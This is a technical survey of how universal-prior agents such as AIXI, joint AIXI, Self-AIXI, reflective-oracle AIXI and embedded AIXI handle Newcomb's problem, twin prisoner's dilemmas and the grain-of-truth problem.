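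As Leike and Hutter point out, agents like AIXI typically work well only if the true environment is one of their hypotheses. A predictor that runs AIXI exactly breaks this condition. This does little harm in the repeated opaque game, because AIXI can't distinguish such a predictor from a program that fills box B according to AIXI's action. It does more harm in the repeated transparent game. Suppose the predictor fills box B in each round only if AIXI would leave box A on seeing both boxes full, and AIXI never would. AIXI can then learn that box B is always empty, but not that it is empty because of what AIXI would have done had it been full.

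### Three theories for an agent that acts repeatedly

One response is to give the agent beliefs about its own actions. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) does this with a model μ that assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The model also has a hidden state s, which can influence both. In Newcomb's problem, s is whether box B is full. The model must give every action nonzero probability, because otherwise the agent couldn't condition on it.

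For an agent with a lifetime of m steps, the value of doing aₜ after history h, and then following policy π, is:

V(h aₜ) = Σ_{eₜ} Q(eₜ) · (u(eₜ) + V(h aₜ eₜ))

Here u(eₜ) is the utility of the next percept, V(h aₜ eₜ) is the value of everything after it, and V is zero once the agent's lifetime is over. Q(eₜ) is the probability of the percept, and there are three candidates for it:

- **Action-evidential:** Q(eₜ) = μ(eₜ | h, aₜ). The agent treats its next action as evidence.
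- **Policy-evidential:** Q(eₜ) = μ(eₜ | h, aₜ, πₜ₊₁:ₘ). The agent also treats as evidence everything its policy would have it do from step t + 1 to step m.
- **Causal:** Q(eₜ) = μ(eₜ | h, do(aₜ)). The agent intervenes on its next action, so the action tells it nothing about the hidden state.

A causal agent could instead intervene on its whole future policy, but Everitt and colleagues prove that this makes no difference. Planned interventions don't change what the agent expects to see next, because an intervention isn't evidence.

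Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent couldn't exploit the policy-evidential theory to make rain less likely by planning to do something wildly improbable if it rains. The agent must choose a policy that it would still want to carry out when the time came, and if it did rain, the improbable act usually wouldn't be the best one.

#### Kittens, contracts and a closed box

Everitt and colleagues replace the smoking lesion with a parasite that makes people fond of cats, and smoking with petting a kitten. As in the lesion problem, both evidential agents abstain, while the causal agent pets the kitten.

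In the sequential version, you may first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. Petting a kitten adds 1 to your utility, being ill subtracts 10, and seeing the doctor subtracts 4. You start with an even chance of having the parasite, so you would lose 5 on average from illness, more than the 4 you lose by seeing the doctor. The action-evidential agent goes to the doctor. The policy-evidential agent takes the fact that it wouldn't pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy, so it stays at home. No kitten has appeared yet, and a policy of not petting one doesn't remove the parasite, so this is a worse version of EDT's mistake in the lesion problem.

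Newcomb's problem also has two sequential versions. In one, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. With the contract, two-boxing pays $1,000 less than one-boxing whatever is in box B. If the predictor hasn't made her forecast yet, the causal agent signs and then one-boxes, while the evidential agents don't need the contract. In the other version, the agent may look into box B before choosing. Here are the choices that the three theories made when Everitt and colleagues programmed them:

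| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's problem | One-boxes | One-boxes | Two-boxes |
| With a contract | Doesn't sign, one-boxes | Doesn't sign, one-boxes | Signs, one-boxes |
| With a chance to look | Doesn't look, one-boxes | Doesn't look, one-boxes | Doesn't care, two-boxes |
| Kitten | Doesn't pet | Doesn't pet | Pets |
| Kitten and doctor | Sees doctor, doesn't pet | No doctor, doesn't pet | Sees doctor, pets |

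The evidential agents avoid looking, for the same reason that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold in the transparent game. Even the policy-evidential agent does this, because it isn't updateless: it evaluates a whole policy, but only after updating on what it has seen.

Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much utility an agent gets by following it. They accept none of the three theories, because the causal theory does poorly in Newcomb's problem and the two evidential theories do poorly in the kitten problem. They add that a causal graph cannot represent the logical link between an agent and another copy of its program.

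#### Where AIXI fits in

Everitt and colleagues also write the causal agent's probability for the next percept as a sum over hidden states:

μ(eₜ | h, do(aₜ)) = Σₛ μ(s | h) · μ(eₜ | s, h, aₜ)

AIXI's formula has the same form, with "which program is the true environment" as the hidden state. So AIXI acts like a causal theorist about anything that varies from one program to another. (It goes further in one respect. The causal agent in this model treats its past actions as evidence about the hidden state, but AIXI doesn't.)

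But the causal theory's advice depends on what the modeller counts as a hidden state. Everitt and colleagues show that you can merge all the hidden states into one, and treat the remaining uncertainty as chance, without changing the probability of any action or percept. The causal agent then behaves exactly like the action-evidential one. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding what should count as a hidden state.

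The same ambiguity explains AIXI's behaviour in the opaque game. Suppose the box is full in one program and empty in another, whatever AIXI does, and AIXI doesn't know which program is true. Its action can't shift weight from one program to the other, so it takes both boxes. If a single program links the content to the action, AIXI one-boxes. The universal prior contains programs of both kinds, and their lengths and the evidence determine which kind has more influence. Wyeth and Hutter observe that an agent with a universal prior over its own actions as well as its percepts would reason much like the action-evidential agent.

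### Learning by trial and error

AIXI compares complete hypotheses about its environment. Most practical reinforcement learners are much simpler, and some only keep a running estimate of the reward from each action. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what such learners do when outcomes depend directly on their policy.

They give the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same either way, and careful driving seems to work well. If the company then makes every car careful, other drivers find out and start cutting in front of them. The experiment didn't show this because it measured the effect of individual careful acts before other drivers had adjusted to a careful policy.

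Bell and colleagues model such situations as *Newcomblike decision processes*. In an ordinary decision process, the next state and the reward depend on the current state and the action. In a Newcomblike one, they also depend on the policy π, which here gives the probability of each action in each state. Newcomb's problem becomes a game with a single state. If p is the probability that the agent one-boxes, the predictor fills box B with probability p. A full box is worth 10 and the other box is worth 5:

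One-boxing: 10p on average

Two-boxing: 10p + 5 on average

Under any fixed policy, two-boxing gives 5 more reward than one-boxing. But a policy that one-boxes with probability p has an average reward of p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p. This increases with p, so the best policy is to always one-box, which gives 10, while always two-boxing gives 5.

A learner that takes an action and gets reward r moves its estimate Q for that action a little towards r:

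new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × r

The learning rate α is between 0 and 1. The learner mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another. Suppose it usually one-boxes. When it tries two-boxing, it generally finds the box full, because the predictor responded to its usual behaviour, not to this experiment. It gets 15 instead of 10, so its estimate for two-boxing ends up higher. As it two-boxes more often, the box is more often empty and both estimates fall, but the estimate for two-boxing stays higher. Garrabrant's agent learned to reason like a two-boxer from its random experiments in the same way.

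Bell and colleagues describe where this can end with a concept from philosophical decision theory. A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if every action that it ever takes is among the best actions, given that the agent follows that policy:

If π(a | s) > 0, then a maximises q_π(a | s)

Here q_π(a | s) is the true expected reward for doing a in state s while following π. Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's policy converges, it converges to a strongly ratifiable one. The result assumes that the learner ends up taking only the actions with the best estimates, and that its estimates become accurate once its policy converges. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to two-box every time, so such a learner can converge only to the worst policy available.

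Always one-boxing does meet a weaker condition, that all the actions the agent actually takes are equally good. A learner that stops experimenting can get stuck one-boxing, but it can get stuck in a bad policy just as easily.

A strongly ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may never reach it. If Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to Damascus or Aleppo with the same probabilities as the agent, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy. A learner that always favours whichever city currently looks better never mixes them evenly, so it can't settle on this policy. Learners that mix more smoothly can do better. In a version where meeting Death in Aleppo still pays 5, they reliably learned the optimal policy of going there two-thirds of the time, as long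 as they reduced their exploration slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues built a game with three actions in which these smoother learners almost surely never settle on a policy.

This is consistent with AIXI's success in the repeated opaque game, where the predictor was right about each act, so AIXI found an empty box whenever it two-boxed. Bell and colleagues note that if a predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, the problem is an ordinary decision process. A simple learner can then discover that one-boxing earns more. The learner goes wrong only if the predictor knows its policy but not which days it will experiment.

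Bell and colleagues also point to earlier work on learners that assign values directly to policies. Such a learner compares what it earned while following one policy with what it earned while following another, instead of estimating how well two-boxing pays when everybody expects it to one-box. It usually ends up with the best of the policies it considers.

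## How can a universal-prior agent include itself among its hypotheses?

An FDT agent takes one box because it recognises its own decision function inside the predictor. An agent with a universal prior can do the same only if some of its hypotheses describe worlds that contain it. None of AIXI's hypotheses do, because AIXI is harder to compute than any world it can consider. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, regard this as a fundamental flaw in AIXI as a model of ideal learning, since real environments often contain systems as powerful as the learner. If two AIXIs play a game against each other, neither has a hypothesis that describes its opponent exactly.

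### The grain-of-truth problem

Game theorists had already met a version of this difficulty. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who learn about one another by playing the same game repeatedly. Each player starts with a prior over the strategies the others might use, and always does what is best by its current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that such players come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. The proof requires each prior to contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use.

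It is hard to give a player a prior that covers the other players' strategies, because they are also doing what is best by their own priors. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies such that, if a player's prior covers the class, the player's best strategy is also in the class.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a solution for a small class of strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until some round t, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The class also includes the strategy that never defects first. Whatever weights a player gives to these strategies, its best reply is also in the class. But if you add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may no longer be in the class. The class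 can't include every possible strategy either, because there are too many for each to have positive weight.

Simulation doesn't solve the problem either. If two programs can read each other's code and each runs the other to predict its move, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on, and neither ever makes a move. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game of matching pennies to show that any other method of perfect prediction would also fail. Each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. If player 1 is going to show heads, player 2 will foresee this and show tails. But player 1 will foresee that and show tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it would show heads. No pair of fixed choices is consistent with both players predicting correctly. A halting oracle, like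 the one in Slepnev's model of UDT, wouldn't help, because it can answer questions about ordinary programs but not about programs that consult it.

### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to include an agent in its own hypotheses is to stop treating its actions as inputs. Wyeth and Hutter study such an agent, called *joint AIXI*. It assumes that a single unknown process generates the whole series of actions and percepts. Its hypotheses are therefore universes instead of environments, and each universe ρ assigns a probability to the agent's next action as well as to its next percept.

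Let wᵨ(h) be the weight of ρ after history h, and let M be the universal prior over complete histories. When joint AIXI considers an action aₜ, it predicts the next percept as follows:

M(eₜ | h, aₜ) = Σᵨ wᵨ(h, aₜ) · ρ(eₜ | h, aₜ)

wᵨ(h, aₜ) = wᵨ(h) · ρ(aₜ | h) / M(aₜ | h)

M(aₜ | h) is the action's average probability over all the universes, weighted by wᵨ(h). (Wyeth and Hutter's printed formula for the new weight leaves out the universe's prior weight, but their derivation requires it.) The weights in AIXI's version of the first line don't depend on the action, but in joint AIXI's version, when the agent supposes that it takes an action, weight moves towards the universes in which it was likely to take that action.

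For a simple illustration, suppose joint AIXI is about to play Newcomb's problem and considers only two universes, each with weight ½. In one, box B is full and the agent one-boxes with probability 0.99. In the other, box B is empty and the agent one-boxes with probability 0.01. When the agent supposes that it one-boxes, the weight of the first universe rises to

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99

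When Joint AIXI supposes that it two-boxes, the same weight falls to 0.01. It therefore values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, although its action doesn't affect the box in either universe. AIXI would leave both weights at ½ and take both boxes. Because Joint AIXI reasons evidentially, it would refuse to pet the kitten if the parasite problem were set up with two similar universes.

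Wyeth and Hutter also mention a variant that updates the weights only on how well each universe has predicted the percepts, not the actions. In the example above, this agent would take both boxes. But if a single universe tossed a coin to settle both the action and the content of the box, the agent would still treat its action as evidence within that universe. So it gives some weight to both causal and evidential reasoning, and it predicts at least as well as AIXI, up to a constant factor.

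Solomonoff's guarantee may not ensure that joint AIXI learns what its world is like. The guarantee applies when the data come from a source that the prior covers. The percepts may come from such a source, but the actions don't, because the agent chooses them by a calculation that none of its hypotheses can reproduce. Wyeth and Hutter know of no useful guarantee about these actions, so they assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

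They then consider about the simplest world possible, in which each percept is a copy of the action. A person would notice this quickly. But an earlier theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane implies that for some series of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the percept will copy the action, because its probability for the correct percept keeps dropping below some fixed level less than 1. AIXI doesn't have this problem, because the program that copies the action has positive weight in its prior and always predicts correctly, whatever the actions are.

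The failure comes from programs that stop producing output, which can make the probabilities of the next symbols sum to less than 1. If the agent divides each probability by this sum, they add up to 1 again. Wyeth and Hutter show that with this correction, called *normalisation*, the agent can learn any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts. Its probability for the correct percept approaches 1, even if an adversary chooses the actions. The agent therefore fails in the echo world because it keeps expecting that there might be no percept at all, not because it comes to expect the opposite percept.

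Neither theorem establishes how joint AIXI would behave. It chooses its own actions, and it may never choose a series that misleads it. No computable rule produces such a series, but joint AIXI doesn't follow a computable rule, so it might still produce one. The positive result covers only worlds without chance. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to worlds with chance, but the question remains open.

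### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* in 2023, predicts its own actions for a different reason. At every step, AIXI plans from scratch by searching through all the futures it might bring about. Practical systems such as MuZero save some of this work by training a model to predict the good moves that their search finds. Self-AIXI replaces the search entirely with a prediction of its own behaviour.

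The agent has a prior over environments, as AIXI does, and a separate prior over policies that it might turn out to be following. The second prior gives it a forecast ζ of its own actions:

ζ(aₜ | h) = Σ_π ω_π(h) · π(aₜ | h)

Here ω_π(h) is the weight of policy π after history h. For each available action, the agent estimates the expected reward of taking that action now and behaving as ζ predicts afterwards. It takes the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to do slightly better than it predicted, and it learns from its own improvement. Catt and colleagues also tested a small practical version of this agent against a similar version of AIXI. The self-predicting agent did better in three environments and equally well in two.

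Self-AIXI can have beliefs about what kind of agent it is, but these tell it nothing about what kind of world it is in. As Wyeth and Hutter put it, the weight of a policy π together with an environment ν is a product:

w(ν, π) = 2^(−K(ν)) · 2^(−K(π))

K is the length of the shortest program for each policy or environment. The weights remain a product as the agent learns, because its actions are evidence only about the policy and its percepts are evidence only about the environment. Suppose the agent starts out undecided about whether it is a one-boxer and whether box B is full. If it supposes that it one-boxes, it becomes more confident that it is a one-boxer, but its probability that the box is full stays at ½. It therefore has the same reason as AIXI to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

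The agent treats its action as evidence about its later actions. For example, it might turn down a first cigarette because smoking one would suggest that it will smoke many more. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that one of the formulas in the original paper does not update on the latest action, which would remove even this use of actions as evidence. They think this is probably a mistake.

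Catt and colleagues prove that the expected reward of Self-AIXI approaches that of AIXI, assuming its policy is "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that the agent doesn't misjudge options it never tries. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives an example of such a misjudgment. An agent who is an excellent swimmer wants to reach another island. Once in the water, it could swim across or let itself drown. If it isn't sure that it would choose to swim, it may never jump in, and so never find out. AIXI would plan to jump in and then swim. Wyeth tried to prove convergence for a related agent from a clearer assumption about self-trust, but has since marked that theorem as broken.

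The proof also requires the agent's own policy to be in the class of policies it considers, which is the grain-of-truth problem again. Catt and colleagues left the construction of such a class to later work.

### Reflective oracles

Every method so far fails because some program can look up what it is predicted to do and then do the opposite. A *reflective oracle* gets around this by sometimes answering at random. You give the oracle a program T, an input x and a number p between 0 and 1, and ask whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. The program may toss coins, and may consult the same oracle. The oracle has to obey two rules:

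- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers "yes".
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers "no".

In all other cases it may give either answer, with any probabilities. These include the case where the probability of a 1 is exactly p, and some cases where T might run forever without any output.

A program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". An oracle that always answered "yes" would be wrong, because the program would always output 0, and one that always answered "no" would be wrong because the program would always output 1. But if the oracle answers "yes" with probability ½, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½. The oracle may give either answer in that case, so there is no contradiction.

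An agent with two options can use the oracle to choose between them. Let V(heads) and V(tails) be the expected payoffs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ × (1 + V(heads) − V(tails))

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than ½. The answer is "yes" if heads is better and "no" if tails is better, and in a tie the oracle may choose at random. The agent never has to simulate its opponent.

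In matching pennies, let a be the probability that player 1 shows heads and b the probability that player 2 does, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0. For player 1, heads is worth b and tails is worth 1 − b, so its program outputs 1 with probability b. For player 2, heads is worth 1 − a and tails is worth a, so its program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If a were greater than ½, player 2 would always show tails. Player 1 would then always show tails too, so a would be 0, which is a contradiction. If a were less than ½, player 2 would always show heads. Player 1 would then always show heads too, so a would be 1, which is also a contradiction. So a must be ½, and the same reasoning shows that b is ½.

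This is the only Nash equilibrium of the game. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for each equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that makes them play it. In standard game theory, a game's description must list the players and allow them to randomise, but here the players are ordinary programs in the world and the randomness comes from the oracle.

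### An agent among its own hypotheses

Leike and colleagues use a reflective oracle to build a version of AIXI. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a program with access to the oracle can generate, including every ordinary computable one. They prove that a program with the oracle can carry out the best policy under such a prior. The environments can therefore contain other agents of the same kind, which solves the grain-of-truth problem for a very large class of environments.

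The last section showed that no program can implement AIXI, because an environment could reward only the action AIXI wasn't about to take. This argument doesn't rule out reflective AIXI, because an environment can query the oracle for the probability of each action but can't predict the coin toss that later chooses one. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor describe the equivalent case for prediction, in which the environment always outputs the bit the predictor considers less likely. The predictor learns to give each bit a probability of ½, which is correct.

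No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. However, Leike and colleagues show that at least one is *limit-computable*, which means a program can produce guesses that get ever closer to the oracle's answers. The program lists all possible questions and makes a table of rough answers to the first few. It then runs the programs in those questions for a limited time to check that the answers don't break the rules. If the table passes, the program adds another question, allows more time and makes the answers more precise. If no extension of the table passes, it goes back and changes earlier answers. It goes back to any given point only a finite number of times, so each answer eventually settles.

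You can stop this program at any time and use its current guesses, though you can't know how good they are. Because the agent needs only the oracle's answers, a program can approximate its policy in the same way, which isn't possible for standard AIXI with an infinite horizon. Reflective AIXI can reason about its equals and is easier to approximate, so Wyeth and Hutter think it may be underappreciated. It still assumes unlimited computing power, so it can't describe an agent that has to decide what is worth thinking about.

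Earlier results had suggested that no such solution was possible. Dean Foster and Peyton Young considered games with small random changes to the players' payoffs. In matching pennies, a player randomises only if heads and tails look exactly equally good, which they almost never would after such a change. The players would then stop randomising and fail to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't allow changes by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also fills in the behaviour of programs that never produce an output, which can shift the players' beliefs enough to make the two options tie exactly. This is a sound answer to the theorem, but it relies heavily on the oracle.

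Wyeth and colleagues then apply Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to show that reflective players in a repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium if they all know the rules but not one another's strategies. In matching pennies, players who care little about later rounds come to show heads about half the time.

Agents that don't know the rules of the game can get stuck. In an example from Leike and colleagues, player 1 keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always shows heads. Player 2 wins only a third of the time and could win every round by changing its strategy. But each player's prior makes it almost certain that it will never win again if it departs from its habit, so neither tries. Agents that use *Thompson sampling* avoid this. They pick one hypothesis at random according to its current weight, act for a while as if it were true, and then pick again. They therefore explore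 enough to approach a Nash equilibrium even in a game whose rules they don't know.

All of these results require the players to share one oracle. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, where both keeping left and both keeping right are Nash equilibria. If the first driver's oracle selects left and the second driver's selects right, they crash, although each has reasoned correctly by its own oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify a shared oracle for separate players, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is more reasonable for an agent that uses the oracle to predict only itself and its environment. They use the oracle this way to give Self-AIXI the class of policies it was missing.

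### The twin still defects

An agent with a reflective oracle can consider a world that contains its own twin, and can know that they run the same program. Suppose two such agents play the twin prisoner's dilemma once. Each agent compares its options by replacing its own output with each act in turn, while leaving the twin's program unchanged. It may know that its twin is exactly as likely to cooperate as it is, but it holds the twin's probability fixed during the comparison. Defecting then earns $1,000 more, as it does for any CDT agent, so both agents defect, which is the only Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano built their agents to follow CDT. The later versions also multiply the players' separate probabilities to get the probability of their simultaneous actions, so given what has already happened, no player's act is evidence about another's.

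The same calculation applies to a predictor who fills box B by asking the oracle about the agent. Unlike AIXI, the agent can represent this predictor exactly. But when it considers taking one box instead of two, it holds the oracle's answer to the predictor fixed, so it takes both.

Self-knowledge alone therefore doesn't make an agent cooperate with its twin. Its beliefs must also connect its own action with what its copies do. Wyeth has proposed giving a reflective oracle to an agent like joint AIXI, which learns about the world from its own actions. He expects the oracle to affect how the agent plays against copies of itself, but hasn't yet studied that case.

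## Does a universal prior link the agent's own choice to the prediction?

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues argue that a universal prior links an agent's act to what its copies do, without anyone having to add the link. Their agent has a universal prior over whole universes that include the agent itself, and two copies of it can cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma. They claim that this agent captures some of the core intuitions of FDT without using logical counterfactuals.

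### Acting as if to choose a universe

The agent updates in the same way as joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter studied. When the agent supposes that it takes some act, it shifts weight to the universes in which it was likely to take that act.

This is easiest to see in universes without chance. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem considers these four:

| What the agent does | Box B | Payoff | Weight |
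| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes one box | Full | $1,000,000 | 0.4 |
| Takes one box | Empty | $0 | 0.1 |
| Takes both boxes | Full | $1,001,000 | 0.1 |
| Takes both boxes | Empty | $1,000 | 0.4 |

To evaluate one-boxing, the agent drops the two universes in which it takes both boxes. It scales up the weights of the other two so they add to 1, which gives 0.8 and 0.2, so one-boxing is worth $800,000. The same calculation for two-boxing gives 0.2 × $1,001,000 + 0.8 × $1,000 = $201,000, so the agent takes one box.

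In general, after history h, an agent that looks one step ahead gives act a this value:

V(h, a) = Σᵨ wᵨ(h, a) · Vᵨ(h, a)

Here wᵨ(h, a) is the weight of universe ρ once the agent supposes it takes action a, and Vᵨ(h, a) is the expected reward from then on in that universe. Other versions of the agent plan further ahead.

Each row of the table fixes both the act and the contents of the box. The agent can't change which row is real, but it doesn't know which one is, or which policy it is following, so both acts remain possible as far as it knows. Meulemans and colleagues describe the agent as acting *as if* its actions decided which universe it lives in.

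### Policies and environments that share code

The agent one-boxes here because of the weights I chose for the example.

With a weight of 0.25 on every row, one-boxing would be worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, so the agent would take both boxes. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that if the weight of every universe is the weight of its policy times the weight of its environment, the agent behaves exactly like one that treats the two separately, such as AIXI or Self-AIXI. Only a *coupled* prior, in which the weights don't multiply in this way, can make it behave differently.

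They measure the coupling between a policy π and an environment ν by their *degree of structural similarity*:

S(π, ν) = log₂ [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ]

Here w(π, ν) is the prior weight of the universe that combines the two, and w(π) and w(ν) are their separate weights. In the table, "takes one box" and "full" each have a total weight of 0.5, so their similarity is log₂(0.4 / 0.25), or about 0.68 bits. Rearranging the formula shows what this means for the agent:

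w(ν | π) = 2^S · w(ν)

If the agent learned that it was a one-boxer, the probability of a full box would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, a factor of 2^0.68 = 1.6.

A universal prior couples policies with environments because it gives more weight to universes with shorter programs, and a program can use the same piece of code twice. Suppose the shortest program for an agent's policy takes 1,000 bits. A predictor holds a copy of the policy, and the shortest program for an environment containing her takes 1,050 bits. A program for the whole universe needs to spell out the policy only once, so it might take 1,060 bits. The similarity is then roughly

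1,000 + 1,050 − 1,060 = 990 bits

If the prior treated the policy and the environment separately, the pair would have a weight of about 2^(−2,050). Its actual weight is about 2^(−1,060), which is 2^990 times as much. Put another way, the environment costs 1,050 bits on its own but only 60 more bits once the policy is given. (This ignores a constant, and it counts only the shortest program for each item.)

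The main theorem about coupling states that the Solomonoff prior is *unboundedly coupled*, which means that for any number s, however large, some policy and some environment have a similarity of more than s bits. This holds for every choice of universal computer, every way of encoding programs and every oracle, as long as the agent has at least two possible actions and two possible percepts. Changing the universal computer usually changes the length of a program by no more than a constant, so the choice of computer could explain a small amount of coupling but not unlimited coupling.

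Like the example above, the proof uses a policy and an environment that are both very complex but share most of their code, so describing both takes hardly more bits than describing one. Meulemans and colleagues admit that the family of universes they use is contrived. They then extend the result to any two program templates that share subroutines, provided there are infinitely many such universes and an observer could work out what the subroutines do from the behaviour of the finished programs.

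Coupling can also improve the agent's predictions. The standard upper limit on a universal predictor's total error is the number of bits needed to describe the truth. In the example, the limit is 1,060 bits for an agent with the coupled prior and 2,050 bits for one that treats its policy and its environment separately. The actual errors may be much closer together than these limits. When errors are averaged over all universes, weighted by the coupled prior, the coupled predictor never does worse than the other.

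### An oracle for the agent's own predictions

Joint AIXI's prior is also coupled, but none of its hypotheses can reproduce the agent's own behaviour. To fix this, Meulemans and colleagues introduce the *reflective universal inductor*, a universal predictor whose hypotheses include programs that query the predictor itself.

Programs reach it through an oracle. A program queries the oracle with a history h, a bit b and a number p to check whether the next bit after h will be b with probability greater than p. This probability is an average over all the programs in the prior, including those that use the oracle. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, which avoids contradiction, as it does in a reflective oracle. A program can find the probability by repeated halving, testing first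 ½, then ¼ or ¾ depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries locate it to within a thousandth.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that at least one such oracle exists for every suitable prior, though there may be several. This needs proof because the oracle's answers depend on programs whose behaviour depends on its answers.

The inductor is closer to Solomonoff's original method than a reflective oracle is. A reflective oracle supplies an answer for programs that run forever without output, whereas the inductor gives their missing output no weight. But with the inductor, a program must fix a limit on how many queries it can make before printing each bit, so an agent can't plan over an infinite future. It can only look further ahead and calculate more precisely as time goes on. All agents that use the inductor must also have the same prior. Meulemans and colleagues therefore build a second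 version of their agent with an ordinary reflective oracle, which allows infinite planning and different priors.

They call both versions *embedded AIXI*. The agents' hypotheses in both versions include a universe that contains such agents, so each agent's prior has a grain of truth. Its predictions of both its own acts and its percepts therefore approach the true probabilities.

### Why the twins can cooperate

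Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium for players who treat their own actions as evidence about the other players. The definitions build partly on Spohn's dependency equilibria.

In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each player follows a policy that is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its action indicates, and those beliefs assign the right probabilities to everything that actually happens.

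Suppose twins play a single prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each believes that both will cooperate with probability 1 − ε and that both will defect with a tiny probability ε. Each twin's expected payoff is then 2 conditional on cooperating and 1 conditional on defecting, because it believes the other will make the same choice. These payoffs stay the same as ε shrinks to zero, so both twins cooperate, and what they see confirms their beliefs.

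But each player could instead give the tiny probability ε to the case in which it defects and its twin cooperates. Defecting would then be worth 3, so the player would defect. As ε shrinks to zero, the probability of mutual cooperation approaches 1 under both sets of beliefs. They differ only in what the twin does if the player defects, which neither player is expected to do.

An *embedded equilibrium* takes the answer to this question from outside the agent. It uses the true probabilities for acts the players take and a *dependency distribution*, q, for acts they never take. This distribution represents how the players' policies are related. For instance, if a researcher trains agents under a rule that they must all share one set of parameters, q covers only universes in which they do. With this q, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in the twin prisoner's dilemma and mutual defection isn't,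 because a defector who considers cooperating expects its twin to cooperate as well. If q instead holds the other players' policies fixed, the result is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and the twins defect.

So q plays much the same role as the graph G in FDT, and like G, it must be either given to the agent or learned. An agent with a universal prior should be able to learn the relation for itself, and a repeated version of the game shows how it might.

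In this version, two identical agents play the same prisoner's dilemma many times, and each cares only about the current round. They don't know they are identical, so each starts with probability α that the other is a copy of itself, and otherwise treats the other's policy as a separate draw from the same prior. Cooperating raises a player's payoff by 1 if the other is a copy (from 1 to 2) and lowers it by 1 if the other isn't, whatever the other does. So a player cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

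If α is below ½, both players start by defecting. But each round in which they act alike is evidence that they are copies. Let mₖ be the prior probability that a policy defects for k rounds against a defector. After k rounds of mutual defection, the odds that the other player is a copy are

α : (1 − α) · mₖ

Suppose α is 0.1 and mₖ halves with each of the first few rounds. The probability of a copy is about 0.47 after three rounds and 0.64 after four, so the players defect four times and then cooperate forever. If α is too low, they may never cooperate, because some policies always defect and mₖ can't fall below their weight. If that weight is 0.02, players with α below about 0.0196 defect forever.

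Meulemans and colleagues think that a preference for simple hypotheses justifies a large α, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents. But this compares only two universes. The second agent can be a copy in only one way but can differ in a vast number of ways, and the weights of all those universes add up. How the totals compare depends on how many bits it takes to specify "run the same program again" compared with "run some other program", which doesn't change with the length of the agent's policy. A universal prior will give α some reasonable positive value, but the argument doesn't show that this value is large.

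An agent like AIXI can also learn to cooperate in this game. It needs only a hypothesis in which its own act makes the other player do the same, and the calculation is almost identical. Meulemans and colleagues point out that this hypothesis gets the causes wrong, since the other player is a separate agent that moves at the same time. AIXI one-boxed in the repeated opaque game for a similarly bad reason. The new agent can cooperate while correctly believing that the other player runs the same program.

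### Does the agent follow FDT?

Meulemans and colleagues classify their agent as action-evidential, like one described by Everitt, Leike and Hutter. They chose evidential decision theory because it allows a way to cooperate that CDT doesn't, and because current AI models that predict sequences estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily represent interventions. They set FDT aside because they considered it hard to formalise for an agent that acts repeatedly.

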